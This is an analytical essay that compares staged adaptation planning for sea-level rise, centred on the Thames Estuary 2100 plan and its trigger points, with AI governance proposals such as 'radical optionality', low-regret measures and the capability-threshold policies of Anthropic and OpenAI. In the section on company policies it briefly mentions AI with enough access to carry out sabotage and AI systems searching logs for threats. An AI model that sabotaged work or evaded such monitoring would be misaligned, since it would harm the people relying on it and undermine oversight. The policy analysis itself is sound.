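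Next, the planners assemble the measures into sequences. The town could raise its walls, then build a barrier before the rise reached 0.6 m and replace it with the larger one before 1.0 m. It could also skip the higher walls and build the first barrier sooner, or raise the walls and later move the homes. Some sequences make no sense, such as moving the homes first and then building a barrier with little left to protect.

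Planners usually draw the result like a metro map, as Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel (2019) explain in *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)*. Each measure is a line along an axis of time or sea-level rise, ending at the measure's tipping point. Stations mark where the town can switch from one measure to another. The map can also show opportunity tipping points, where a measure becomes attractive, perhaps because the old walls need rebuilding anyway.

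The planners compare the routes by cost, side effects and how many later choices each leaves open, then pick the first actions. If the best routes all begin with higher walls, the town can start building them without deciding whether it will ever build a barrier. It also needs to protect the later choices, for instance by reserving a site for the barrier on the riverbank. If the council lets a developer build flats there, it may rule out the barrier without having discussed it.

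Real options analysis estimates the monetary value of this flexibility. Suppose reserving the site costs the town 4 million in lost development, and in 20 years the town will know whether it needs the barrier. If it does, buying back a site covered in flats would cost an extra 20 million. With a 50% chance of needing the barrier, the expected saving is 10 million in 20 years' time, which is worth about 5.5 million today at a discount rate of 3% a year. This is more than the 4 million cost, so reserving the site is worthwhile unless the chance of needing the barrier is below about 36%. The calculation assumes the town would build the barrier if it needed one.

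### Where to put the trigger

The last step is to choose the signposts and trigger points. A town that waits for its barrier's tipping point has waited too long, because it still has to build the replacement. The trigger has to come earlier by the amount the sea will rise in the meantime, plus something for error:

trigger level = tipping level − (rate of change × lead time) − safety margin

The flood barrier in the table fails at 1.0 m. If its replacement takes 25 years to plan and build, the sea rises 10 mm a year, and the town wants a margin of 0.1 m, the trigger is:

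1.0 m − (0.010 m × 25) − 0.1 m = 0.65 m

Work starts when the rise reaches 0.65 m. The replacement opens at 0.90 m, with ten years to spare.

If the rate doubles to 20 mm a year, the sea rises half a metre during the work and the trigger falls to 0.40 m. With the old trigger of 0.65 m, the town's barrier would reach its limit 17.5 years into the work, 7.5 years before the replacement opened. The town may also have passed the new trigger already, through no mistake of its own, if the rate doubles when the rise stands at 0.5 m. Starting work that day, it could finish just as the old barrier reached its limit, with no margin.

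With a trigger of 0.65 m, the safety margin lets the town cope with a rise of up to 14 mm a year, or with a ten-year delay in construction at the original 10 mm, but not with both. Triggering much earlier wastes money. If the town starts at 0.40 m and the rate stays at 10 mm a year, it opens the new barrier with 35 years of life left in the old one. *Graphical Instruments for a timely adaptation to Climate Change* defines adapting "on time" as neither so early that it wastes money nor so late that it allows avoidable damage, and recommends testing whether a plan can meet that standard before it is adopted.

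The formula uses the rate of rise over the next 25 years, which can't be measured yet. At Southend, at the mouth of the Thames, the sea rose by an average of 3.6 mm a year between 1990 and 2018. In the highest of the 2018 national projections, it rises 1.15 m between 1990 and 2100, or about 10 mm a year. The trigger in the example would be 0.81 m at the measured rate and about 0.64 m at the projected one. Adaptive planning therefore still requires a forecast, but only over the lead time of a structure's successor instead of the life of the structure itself. That is a large improvement when the structure may stand for a century.

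### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

The best-known plan of this kind is Thames Estuary 2100, published in 2012 by the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England. It covers London and the Thames Estuary, where walls, embankments and barriers protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion. The agency based the plan on 90 cm of sea-level rise by 2100 but designed it to cope with up to 2.7 m.

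The plan depends on how the Thames Barrier works. Upstream, in central and west London, river walls keep out ordinary high tides, and the barrier closes against storm tides that would come over them. As the sea rises, more tides would come over the walls, so the barrier has to close more often. Each closure takes time from maintenance and blocks shipping. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100: 10-year monitoring review* (2021) sets the limit at an average of 50 closures a year. The barrier could therefore become unreliable through overuse while it is still tall enough to hold back a storm. Raising the upstream walls delays that point because the agency can leave the barrier open for higher tides.

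The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* sets out seven options for the later part of the century. The agency could upgrade the existing barrier, with or without four areas of marsh to store flood water. It could build a new barrier downstream, in Long Reach or Gravesend Reach, with one set of gates. Or it could have a barrier with ship locks and two sets of gates at any of the three sites. The double-gated designs cost too much to justify on current projections, but the agency expects to need one by 2120 whatever it does first. It could add the second set of gates to either of the new barriers or to the upgraded existing one, so none of these first choices rules out a double-gated barrier later. Much later, it may have to close the river off permanently with a barrage.

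The agency doesn't have to choose between the options until 2040. Until then, it has to secure the right to land for all of them, including sites it will probably never use, in an estuary where demand for land is very high. The hypothetical town has the same problem with its riverbank site, on a much smaller scale.

The agency tracks ten indicators to learn whether the plan still fits. They cover sea level, extreme water levels, river flows, the condition of the defences, barrier operations, people and property, erosion, habitat, the social and commercial value of the river, and attitudes to flood risk. It reviews these every five years and updates the whole plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. If projected sea-level rise speeds up, the agency brings deadlines forward, and it can push them back if the rise slows, but the planned wall heights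 stay the same. A large enough change would lead it to consider a different pathway.

The Environment Agency's first review, *Thames Estuary 2100: 5-year review* (2016), changed nothing. The agency reported that the sea had risen by about 4.5 mm a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than the plan assumed, but judged this to be within the expected range. It found no trend in barrier closures. It also had no data on waves, could not accurately measure the habitat between high and low tide, and had no results on land-use planning, so it was not yet monitoring everything it had set out to.

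The ten-year review led to much larger changes, which the agency published in 2023. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and its other guidance give these dates:

| Step | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the barrier's future | 2050 | 2040 |
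| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream defences again | 2100 | 2090 |

The 2012 plan favoured upgrading the existing barrier or building a new one at Long Reach. When the agency recalculated the costs and benefits, it found the options much closer together and decided to keep all of them open.

The agency brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years because its forecast had changed, not because a measured indicator had crossed a threshold. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) links the earlier date to more frequent use of the barrier, but in 2021 the agency had found no statistically significant increase in closures. The new forecast used a higher projection of sea-level rise and a higher starting level for spring tides, the largest of the regular tides. *Thames Barrier future closure numbers tool* describes how Brand and Haigh then simulated many possible futures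 to estimate when closures would reach the limit. The simulations accounted for storm surges, river flow and natural tidal cycles that make some years worse than others, and the results supported moving the deadline to 2050.

The agency moved the decision on the barrier from 2050 to 2040 because it wanted more time for planning and approval, although it still expected to need the new defences by 2070. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream walls from five years to between 10 and 15. With the deadline fixed at 2040, the longer planning time alone moves the latest start from 2035 to between 2025 and 2030, before counting any construction time.

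The deadline for replacing the barrier itself may also come earlier. In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that senior officials had told ministers London might need a replacement between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. The reason was again heavier use, with closures expected to reach 50 a year by 2035. The IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted* also covered the *Financial Times* story, but neither it nor The Greenwich Wire names the officials. On the record, the agency has said only that it is assessing options, including an upgrade or replacement.

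If the officials are right, the plan has a serious problem. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build, so the decision has to be made by 2030 to have a replacement working by 2060, and had to be made in 2020 to have one by 2050. Closures would also reach their limit 15 years before the revised deadline for raising the upstream walls. Supporters of adaptive planning can fairly say that regular reviews exist to catch such errors, but the agency may have caught this one too late to replace the barrier comfortably, even after 14 years of monitoring one of the most closely studied estuaries in the world.

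### Finding signals that are early and reliable

Planners want a signal that is early enough to act on and reliable enough to justify spending billions, but it is hard to have both. Between mid-2013 and mid-2014, the Thames Barrier closed 50 times, exactly the limit for an average year. In most years, it has closed five times or fewer. If planners had set the trigger at a single year of 50 closures, they would have started work because of one extraordinarily wet winter.

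Waiting for the disaster itself is much worse. Suppose the yearly chance of a flood triples from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The chance of at least one flood in 25 years rises only from about 2.5% to 7%, so the town will probably see no flood and could easily find that reassuring.

New Zealand's national guidance has recommended adaptive pathways to coastal councils since 2017, and planners there have looked for signals in smaller events. Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, proposed counting how often the sea reaches a chosen height within a set period. Suppose a harmless but unusually high tide now comes once in ten years on average, and the council needs to act by the time it comes once a year. If the council sets its trigger at four such tides in ten years, and the tides occur independently, it has about a 2% chance of a false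 alarm under today's conditions and a 99% chance of detecting the change once the tides come yearly.

The choice is harder in between. If such tides come once every four years, the trigger goes off in about a quarter of ten-year periods, and the council may act decades before it needs to. Stephens and colleagues concluded that planners can design triggers that reliably come before the damage but will struggle to avoid acting too soon, so they wanted councils to watch social, economic and political signals as well.

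The Netherlands has built staged planning into its national Delta Programme, which covers flood protection and fresh water. Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2016) describe this approach, which the Dutch call adaptive delta management, in *On the role of model-based monitoring for adaptive planning under uncertainty*. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) treat timely detection of signals as crucial to such a plan. Their interest was practical, since the team included staff of the commissioner who runs the programme.

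Sea level on that coast shows how long a reliable signal can take to appear. *Evidence of regional sea-level rise acceleration for the North Sea* (Steffelbauer et al., 2022) examined eight tide records, each about a century long, and found that the rise had sped up in the early 1990s, from about 1.7 to 2.7 mm a year. The result held only if the records continued past 2015, because winds and other natural variation hide a change of one millimetre a year. A planner relying on these gauges for proof would have waited more than 20 years, almost as long as it takes to build a barrier. Ice-sheet measurements and climate models can give earlier warning, but with more risk of a false alarm.

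Signals have to work together as well as individually. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (2019) proposes four criteria: relevance, observability, completeness and parsimony. Planners should watch things that affect the plan and that they can measure, cover all the important ways it could fail, and avoid collecting figures that nobody needs. Completeness and parsimony are hard to achieve together. The Thames plan's ten indicators break down into 27 smaller ones, and the agency still had gaps at its first review.

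Someone also has to monitor the indicators. Hermans, Haasnoot and colleagues (2017), in *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways*, ask who should monitor what, when and for whom. On the Thames, one agency measures the tides, forecasts barrier closures and revises the deadlines. Where different bodies do these jobs, the one that sees an indicator reach its trigger point may not be the one that can act on it.

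### The conditions the method relies on

Adaptive pathways work well for sea-level rise partly because the sea usually changes slowly compared with the time it takes to build defences. Even on the Thames, the Environment Agency warns that Antarctic ice could significantly alter the rate. If the rate doubles during construction, the sea will rise by more than the margin the trigger allowed. Where change can come in jumps, as some critics expect of AI, a planner may have to set the trigger so early that it amounts to acting now.

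The signals must also be measurable and keep the same meaning over time. A tide gauge gives nearly the same reading whether or not anyone has a financial interest in the result. Closures of the Thames Barrier are a less consistent signal, because they also depend on the weather, the agency's operating rules and the accuracy of its tide forecasts. The agency assumes that by 2040 it will predict every high tide to within 0.2 m. If it can't, it will close the barrier more often as a precaution and may have to raise the upstream walls sooner, even if sea level rises exactly as expected.

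Planners need to know lead times at least roughly, and the Thames plan shows that even an experienced agency can misjudge them badly. Engineers can estimate construction time much better than the time needed to find the money, win planning permission and acquire the land.

Each measure must also be able to follow the one before it. The agency can add a second set of gates to a barrier that has one, but it can't keep raising the walls through London, because raising them again after 2090 would change the riverside too much. Planners who look only at the next step may choose one that no later measure can follow.

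Finally, some authority has to last long enough to carry out the later steps and have the power to do so, though even then it may not act when a trigger is reached. The Thames plan has deadlines as late as 2120. The Environment Agency maintains only 12% of the estuary's fixed defences, or 39% by length, and landowners and other organisations maintain the rest. In London, an Act of 1879 lets the agency repair a neglected wall and send the owner the bill. Further down the estuary, it can ask owners to contribute to the cost of repairs but has no express power to make them do the work.

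## The case for building government capacity now and deciding on strict rules later

The Thames plan relies on an agency that already employs engineers, reads tide gauges and holds some legal powers. Governments have far less of this capacity for AI. Several writers therefore want governments to build it first and leave strict rules until they know more about what the rules would have to prevent.

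Clark, in *What if the timelines are correct?*, an issue of his newsletter from March 2025, listed four things he had been advocating:

- independent organisations that measure and evaluate AI systems
- closer government monitoring of the economy, so that officials can see the changes AI causes
- investment in chip manufacturing and electricity generation
- more investment in the security of frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced systems

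He called these "no regret" actions because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. He expected it sooner, probably during President Trump's current term, and doubted that these actions would be enough if it came by 2027.

### The premises of radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI turn this idea into a full strategy. They want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while building the ability to regulate it competently if that becomes necessary. Their argument rests on four premises.

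They assume a real possibility that within ten years someone will develop transformative AI, meaning AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They don't argue for this premise, but their case requires only a weak version of it. When Bullock (2026) restated the case in July, he asked readers to grant only some possibility of such AI within about 15 years, and he thought even a small chance was enough.

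Winter and Bullock also argue that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what harm they might cause or how best to prevent it. A detailed law written now could easily target the wrong thing. In 1992, the United States passed a law on audio recording to get ahead of the problems of home taping, but the personal computer soon made it mostly obsolete. Governments also find it hard to change course once they have committed to one way of regulating.

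Winter and Bullock next assume that governments will have to oversee the technology to some degree, because anything so powerful would probably have military uses. This is their answer to libertarians such as Adam Thierer, who want governments to do little beyond enforcing existing laws and helping the industry regulate itself. Opponents of regulation can point to nuclear power, which heavy rules arguably made too expensive. Winter and Bullock reply that almost nobody would use the same argument to defend private ownership of nuclear weapons.

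Finally, the capacity to oversee AI takes years to build. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure testing and draft lawful powers. If it starts only when the danger is unmistakable, it will probably finish too late. Climate planners would recognise this lead-time problem. Winter and Bullock add that an unprepared government might regulate more harshly and less competently, so even companies that dislike regulation have a reason to want officials who understand the technology.

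The strategy is "radical" because its proponents want governments to put almost unlimited money, effort and political capital into preparation. Even if a measure had a 95% chance of achieving nothing, they think the remaining 5% would justify its cost a thousand times over. At those odds, a $100 million agency would break even if success brought $2 billion in benefits, but success would have to bring $2 trillion to justify the cost a thousand times over. A transition on the scale of the industrial revolution could involve sums that large, but only the agency's contribution counts as its benefit, and that could be much smaller.

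### What each measure keeps open

Winter and Bullock choose measures that cost taxpayers money but place almost no burden on AI companies. Several of these would give a government the information it needs to decide whether to write rules, and which ones. Transparency requirements make companies publish material that academics and campaigners can check, while reporting requirements make them send more sensitive details to a government office in confidence. The main American state laws, in California and New York, mostly require publication. The Biden administration proposed a federal reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock estimate would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Once reporting works, Winter and Bullock would add independent audits to check whether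 a company's safety plan is adequate and whether the company follows it.

Companies may leave things out of their reports, so Winter and Bullock also want to protect employees who warn the government about serious risks, even when nobody has broken a law. Their example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal and might have caused significant harm. When employees disclose catastrophic risks, California's AI law protects only those whose job is to assess or manage such risks. Broader protection would give officials a better chance of hearing about such a model in time to act on its release.

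To judge these warnings, a government needs people who can test AI systems. Winter and Bullock propose giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, a basis in law, more money and a wider mandate. They consider hiring the most important measure, and they want governments to recruit more experts than current rules require, so that some are free to take on work nobody has defined yet. They think even Britain's AI Security Institute, which gets roughly ten times CAISI's funding, has far too little money.

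In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality*, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discuss the mistake of adopting rules without the expertise to enforce them, which they associate with Europe's precautionary approach. Support for more government hiring also extends beyond people who study catastrophic risk. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief for the conservative America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) blames pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules for the government's trouble competing with industry. He proposes a part-time reserve of technologists, much like the "reserve corps" that Winter and Bullock suggest for emergencies.

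Departments and allied governments that already exchange information securely can also respond to an emergency together. CAISI and its British counterpart have tested models together before release. Winter and Bullock doubt that anyone could set up secure channels for sharing information in the middle of a crisis, and they expect a well-informed government to need less drastic measures in a crisis.

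Better security preserves the option of withholding a model. A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who steals them can run it. If tests show that a model is dangerous, a company can delay its release, but the delay achieves little if a foreign government already has a copy. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed voluntary security standards. It could then make compliance a condition of grants and contracts.

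Winter and Bullock also want laws that governments can adjust. SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading model built on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. California would have had to pass another bill to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency set the definition, since an agency could have updated it much faster. They also suggest requiring companies to manage their risks while letting them choose how, or writing rules that take effect only when a stated condition occurs.

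The remaining measure is for Congress to hold off on overriding state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal that originally would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Winter and Bullock opposed the proposal because Congress passes few laws (only 27 in 2023), so it was unlikely to repeal the ban or pass federal rules to replace the state laws. They accept that federal law should eventually override some state laws, but only once Congress has decided what to put in their place. Overriding them sooner would repeat the mistake of the council that allows flats on its barrier site.

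### Objections and replies

A libertarian might object that a government with more power to regulate will use it too soon. Winter and Bullock concede that they can't rule this out, and they rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They also point out that most of their measures give officials knowledge and staff, not powers to restrict anyone. That is a fair answer for testing or whistleblower protection, but a weaker one for flexible definitions, since an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can bring more companies under the law without a vote.

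A related objection is that quick, flexible rule-making gives the public less say. Winter and Bullock accept this tension but think an unprepared government would be worse for democracy. They have in mind former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the US government will suddenly take over the development of advanced AI in a project like the one that built the atomic bomb. They argue that officials with other workable options would be less likely to resort to such a takeover.

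A government could also use its new capacity to entrench itself or punish its opponents. Because of this risk, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers off their list, although such powers were a central topic in AI governance research for years. They cite the dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic, in which they thought the government appeared to be abusing wartime powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet they admit that a government might need to force a company to modify a model in a real emergency. One of their partial remedies is to let officials use only AI systems that reliably refuse illegal orders.

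Leaving out emergency powers is probably wise, but it also gives up some options. In a fast-moving disaster, a government that had followed all the advice would understand the problem well but might lack the legal power to stop it.

Others would rely on private regulators. Winter and Bullock like many of these proposals, including one by Clark and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, but note that a competent government office would still have to license the private regulators. A consortium of companies may also write good safety standards but be unable to force a rival to follow them.

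Critics who want strict rules immediately sometimes argue that even a tiny chance of extinction outweighs any finite benefit. Winter and Bullock answer that powerful AI might itself prevent a catastrophe, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that restrictions in democracies would not stop research in authoritarian states. They also tell these critics to support the measures while campaigning for more.

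In another podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can’t Predict the Future* (2026), Bullock discussed the worry that this approach is convenient for industry. Companies did not object to the basic idea of the federal reporting rule, and some have asked for audits. Winter and Bullock's essay describes this support as encouraging, and Bullock's July article adds that companies may prefer competent, targeted rules if the public suddenly demands action. Winter and Bullock also insist that companies cannot decide alone how to weigh AI's risks, because they put their shareholders first.

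The worry still has some force. Winter and Bullock chose measures that cost companies almost nothing, so the companies' support isn't evidence that the measures would make anyone much safer. Clark's list is even more convenient for him, since chip factories, power stations and investment in security would all help his company.

Political will is a harder problem. Winter and Bullock's measures are surely far more realistic than an international ban on frontier development, as they argue. But they acknowledge that the reporting rule is gone, that a Senate bill for federal testing has no serious chance of passing, and that both the United States and the European Union struggle to hire experts. A commenter on Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had just ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence, which would make it harder to build an expert staff there. Winter and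 Bullock also want nearly unlimited spending, while the US government currently funds its testing centre at about a tenth of the British level.

### Agreement between people who expect different futures

Some people who don't expect transformative AI soon also support these measures. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly even when the tools improve quickly. They think that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, and that drastic measures against superintelligence would do real damage if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

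They recommend resilience instead, which means improving society's ability to cope with harm nobody has predicted. Some of the measures they favour, including technical expertise in government, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would help whichever forecast is right. Winter and Bullock also want these three measures.

In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience. He expects frequent "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems. If one country gains $100 billion a year from AI but loses $60 billion to accidents, it ends up $10 billion a year behind a slower rival that gains $70 billion and loses $20 billion. Jackson explores four futures between abundance and catastrophe, and resilience becomes more valuable as the accidents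 get worse. AI brings large benefits in all four, so they can't show whether spending on resilience would be worthwhile if no country gained much from AI.

Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, also written for RAND, believe that an AI revolution is about to begin but may take longer to reshape world politics than some enthusiasts claim. They set out six archetypal strategies for the United States and finish with several no-regret steps as the foundations of a comprehensive strategy. Considering rival strategies adds a second test to the one climate planners use. A government that hasn't decided whether to concentrate on inventing AI or on spreading it through the economy can ask which steps it would need in either case, since a step that serves only one strategy is a gamble even if the forecast is good.

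Mazarr's later advice includes building AI competence in the public sector and AI skills across society, cutting bureaucracy, and supporting uses of AI that widen opportunity, according to the 2026 RAND newsletter *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power*. This programme is much larger than Winter and Bullock's, and less of it depends on whether AI becomes dangerous.

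The most detailed list is *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Fist, Khan and colleagues, who wrote it, are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They are mainly concerned with AI systems that automate AI research, which could speed up progress with little warning. They require each measure to be cheap or clearly beneficial even if that danger never arises. Measures must also target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, and must not slow the spread of existing AI, penalise cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse.

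Their recommendations include at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would place staff inside AI companies. They also want a consortium to develop methods for rival countries to check how each other's AI chips are used without exposing secrets. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on such methods. Without them, a future government that wanted a limited agreement with China might find that neither side could verify it.

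All these writers want governments to see more of what is happening and respond better when something goes wrong, but they disagree about who should have the most powerful systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour competition and openly released models because they think these make society more resilient, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Winter and Bullock want to secure the weights so that someone can still decide to withhold a model. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public, so this disagreement does depend on the forecast.

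### When preparation should end

Like an adaptive pathway, Winter and Bullock's strategy starts with steps that suit many futures, allows for lead time and tries not to close off later choices. But it is vague about trigger points. Winter and Bullock say that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is imminent and dire risks to public safety are appearing, and that it will become mostly unnecessary if progress levels off. They don't specify an indicator for either case, the value it would have to reach or who would monitor it. Bullock acknowledges that people may not agree on when AI has become advanced enough to make regulation a matter of national security.

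*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advise the US president during an imagined AI crisis. It describes each crisis as a "signpost" on the way to a transformative future, using the same word as adaptation planners. The exercises are useful practice for officials, but an adaptive plan needs signposts that appear before the crisis.

Fist and colleagues come closer to supplying the missing part. They want CAISI to set thresholds for unacceptable risk from automated AI research and to plan in advance how companies would move staff and computing power towards safety, resilience and wider use of existing AI. But they leave CAISI to choose the thresholds, and crossing one would only lead officials to consider the shift.

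The omission matters because even a well-prepared government needs time to pass a strict law. Suppose AI becomes dangerous once it can complete hacking jobs that take an expert 100 hours. Suppose also that the length of job it can complete doubles every five months, the pace at which Fist and colleagues say AI's cybersecurity capabilities are growing. If the law takes two years, work on it has to begin when AI can complete jobs of about three and a half hours. Good preparation might cut the two years to one, and the government could then wait until AI could complete jobs of about 19 hours. It would have an extra year to learn what the law should contain, but somebody would still have to decide beforehand to start at 19 hours.

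## The case for commitments that take effect at a capability threshold

In an if-then commitment, a company or regulator states in advance that if an AI system shows a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the system will be delayed if they aren't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an international affairs think tank. By then, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published such policies, and sixteen companies had announced that they intended to have one.

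### Karnofsky's tripwire

Karnofsky's main example is an AI model that could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He uses the term "tripwire" for a capability that triggers a commitment. He imagines a malicious person with a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance (more than 10%, for example) of making and releasing a weapon that causes catastrophic damage.

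The developer of such a model may then offer it only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and may store the weights only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions must not release the model or even keep it.

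Researchers cannot test directly whether a model has crossed the tripwire, because that would mean asking volunteers to build a weapon. They could set volunteers harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, but this is slow and expensive. Most developers use easier tests, such as questions about biology. A model that fails these tests probably cannot replace an expert, but passing them does not show that a model can. Karnofsky therefore includes a buffer by making the safeguards compulsory when tests suggest that the tripwire is near. The buffer serves the same purpose as the safety margin in the coastal town's trigger.

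He thought the arrangement could appeal to people who disagree about the risk. Those who expect the capability soon can expect important safeguards soon, while those who think it will never come can expect to pay for little beyond the tests. Coastal planners get a similar benefit from stating tipping points in metres of sea-level rise instead of years.

The compromise is less likely to satisfy people with strong views. Karnofsky concedes that tests will probably never fully rule out a dangerous capability, so anyone who thinks the danger is huge and imminent may find the framework too lax. Sceptics may object to the buffer because it could make them pay for safeguards on a model that would never have helped anyone build a weapon. People who accept a tripwire can still disagree about what should follow. For example, a risk might justify better security at a company but not a ban on publishing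 a model's weights, since publishing them has large benefits.

Karnofsky didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and he thought the framework would eventually need regulation and probably international coordination. In the meantime, he suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop keeping its promise if a rival that had made no such promise came close to building a more capable model.

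### What the company policies now contain

Rivals have since become central to Anthropic's policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026.

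In the version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It names four capabilities that call for stronger safeguards:

- significantly helping people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons
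- replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind
- having enough access and independence to carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely
- automating or dramatically speeding up the work of large research teams in fields such as AI itself

For a system that can automate research, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even attackers backed by leading states could not cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. This would probably require security at about SL4, a level in RAND's guidelines on protecting model weights from different types of attacker. Anthropic doesn't promise to reach that level on its own, but it does promise to do ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and have other AI systems search the logs for threats, assess its models' behaviour, and publish reports on the results.

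Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold or soon will. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument for safety or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. But if a careless rival is close behind, or Anthropic can't tell how careful the rival is, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Commercial pressure to continue would also be greatest in those situations.

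OpenAI's equivalent is its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers three areas of capability, including biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach, and added a separate document on how its practices fit Californian and European law. According to The Decoder, OpenAI counts a capability as a relevant risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. OpenAI decides whether to release a model based on one report about the model's capabilities and another about how well the safeguards work.

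OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company has strengthened its requirements for when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" a risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the sections on safeguards specify no level of assurance, so they don't commit OpenAI to much. The objection is fair, since two engineers could agree on every fact about a safeguard and still disagree about whether it was sufficient. OpenAI also has a version of the escape clause. According to AINews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

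### The policies compared with an adaptive pathway

The table sets Anthropic's policy, the more detailed of the two on these points, beside the Thames Estuary plan.

| Part of the plan | Thames Estuary 2100 | Anthropic's policy |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Protect London and the estuary from tidal floods | Keep catastrophic risk low across the industry, as a recommendation |
| Tipping point | An average of 50 barrier closures a year | Four capability thresholds |
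| Signposts | Ten indicators, reviewed every five years | Capability tests and the pace of AI progress, reported every three to six months |
| Trigger | Deadlines for decisions, well before the defences fail | The threshold itself, which Anthropic can declare met on the basis of forecasts |
| Lead time | Up to 30 years for a new barrier | None stated for the safeguards each threshold requires |
| Prepared next measure | Seven options, with land to secure for each | Research, monitoring and reports, with stronger security recommended |
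| Alternative sequences | Upgrade the barrier or build at either of two other sites | None, apart from delay in two situations |
| Outside review | Not a condition of the agency's own reviews | Compulsory for some reports |

The policies are strongest on tipping points. Anthropic defines its automated-research threshold precisely enough to debate. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company also crosses it if it sees or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the doubling. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. At twice the rate, one year would bring two years' gains, or 81-fold. Since July, the threshold has also required that progress look likely to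 accelerate further. AI that only kept a slowing field moving at its usual speed would not count.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's approach to triggers is cautious, because a rule that takes effect when a company can't rule out a danger applies earlier than one that requires proof. How much earlier depends on how good the tests are.

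The largest omission is lead time. A town can't stop the sea from rising while it builds defences, but a company that promises to pause can halt its own progress until its safeguards are ready. The original commitments could therefore leave out lead times fairly safely, provided that the company kept its promise and noticed in time that it had reached the threshold. Once a company allows itself to keep going because a rival is close, it has to build safeguards while the risk grows, as the town does, so the trigger has to come earlier.

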